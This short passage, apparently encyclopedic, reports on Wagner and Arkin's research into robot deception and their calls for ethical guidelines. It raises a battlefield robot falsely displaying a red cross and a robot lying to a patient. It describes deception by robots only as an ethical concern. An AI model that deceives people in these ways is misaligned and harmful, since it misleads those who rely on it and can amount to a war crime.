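In their 2011 article, Wagner and Arkin acknowledged that others could use their techniques for "nefarious purposes" and described deception as a potentially unethical capability. They assumed that people would develop it further anyway, so they wanted professional societies and researchers in robot ethics to consider regulations or guidelines before problems appeared. They did not propose any specific rules.

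Arkin called for discussion again in 2012, this time emphasizing that significant ethical concerns can arise when such research results "leak outside the military domain". The Georgia Tech release noted the long history of deception in war and an Army field manual on the subject. Civilian uses raise separate questions, such as whether a robot may lie to a patient, but military uses raise ethical concerns too. The armed robot with the red cross would be on a battlefield, where its deceptive signal could be effective and also a war crime.
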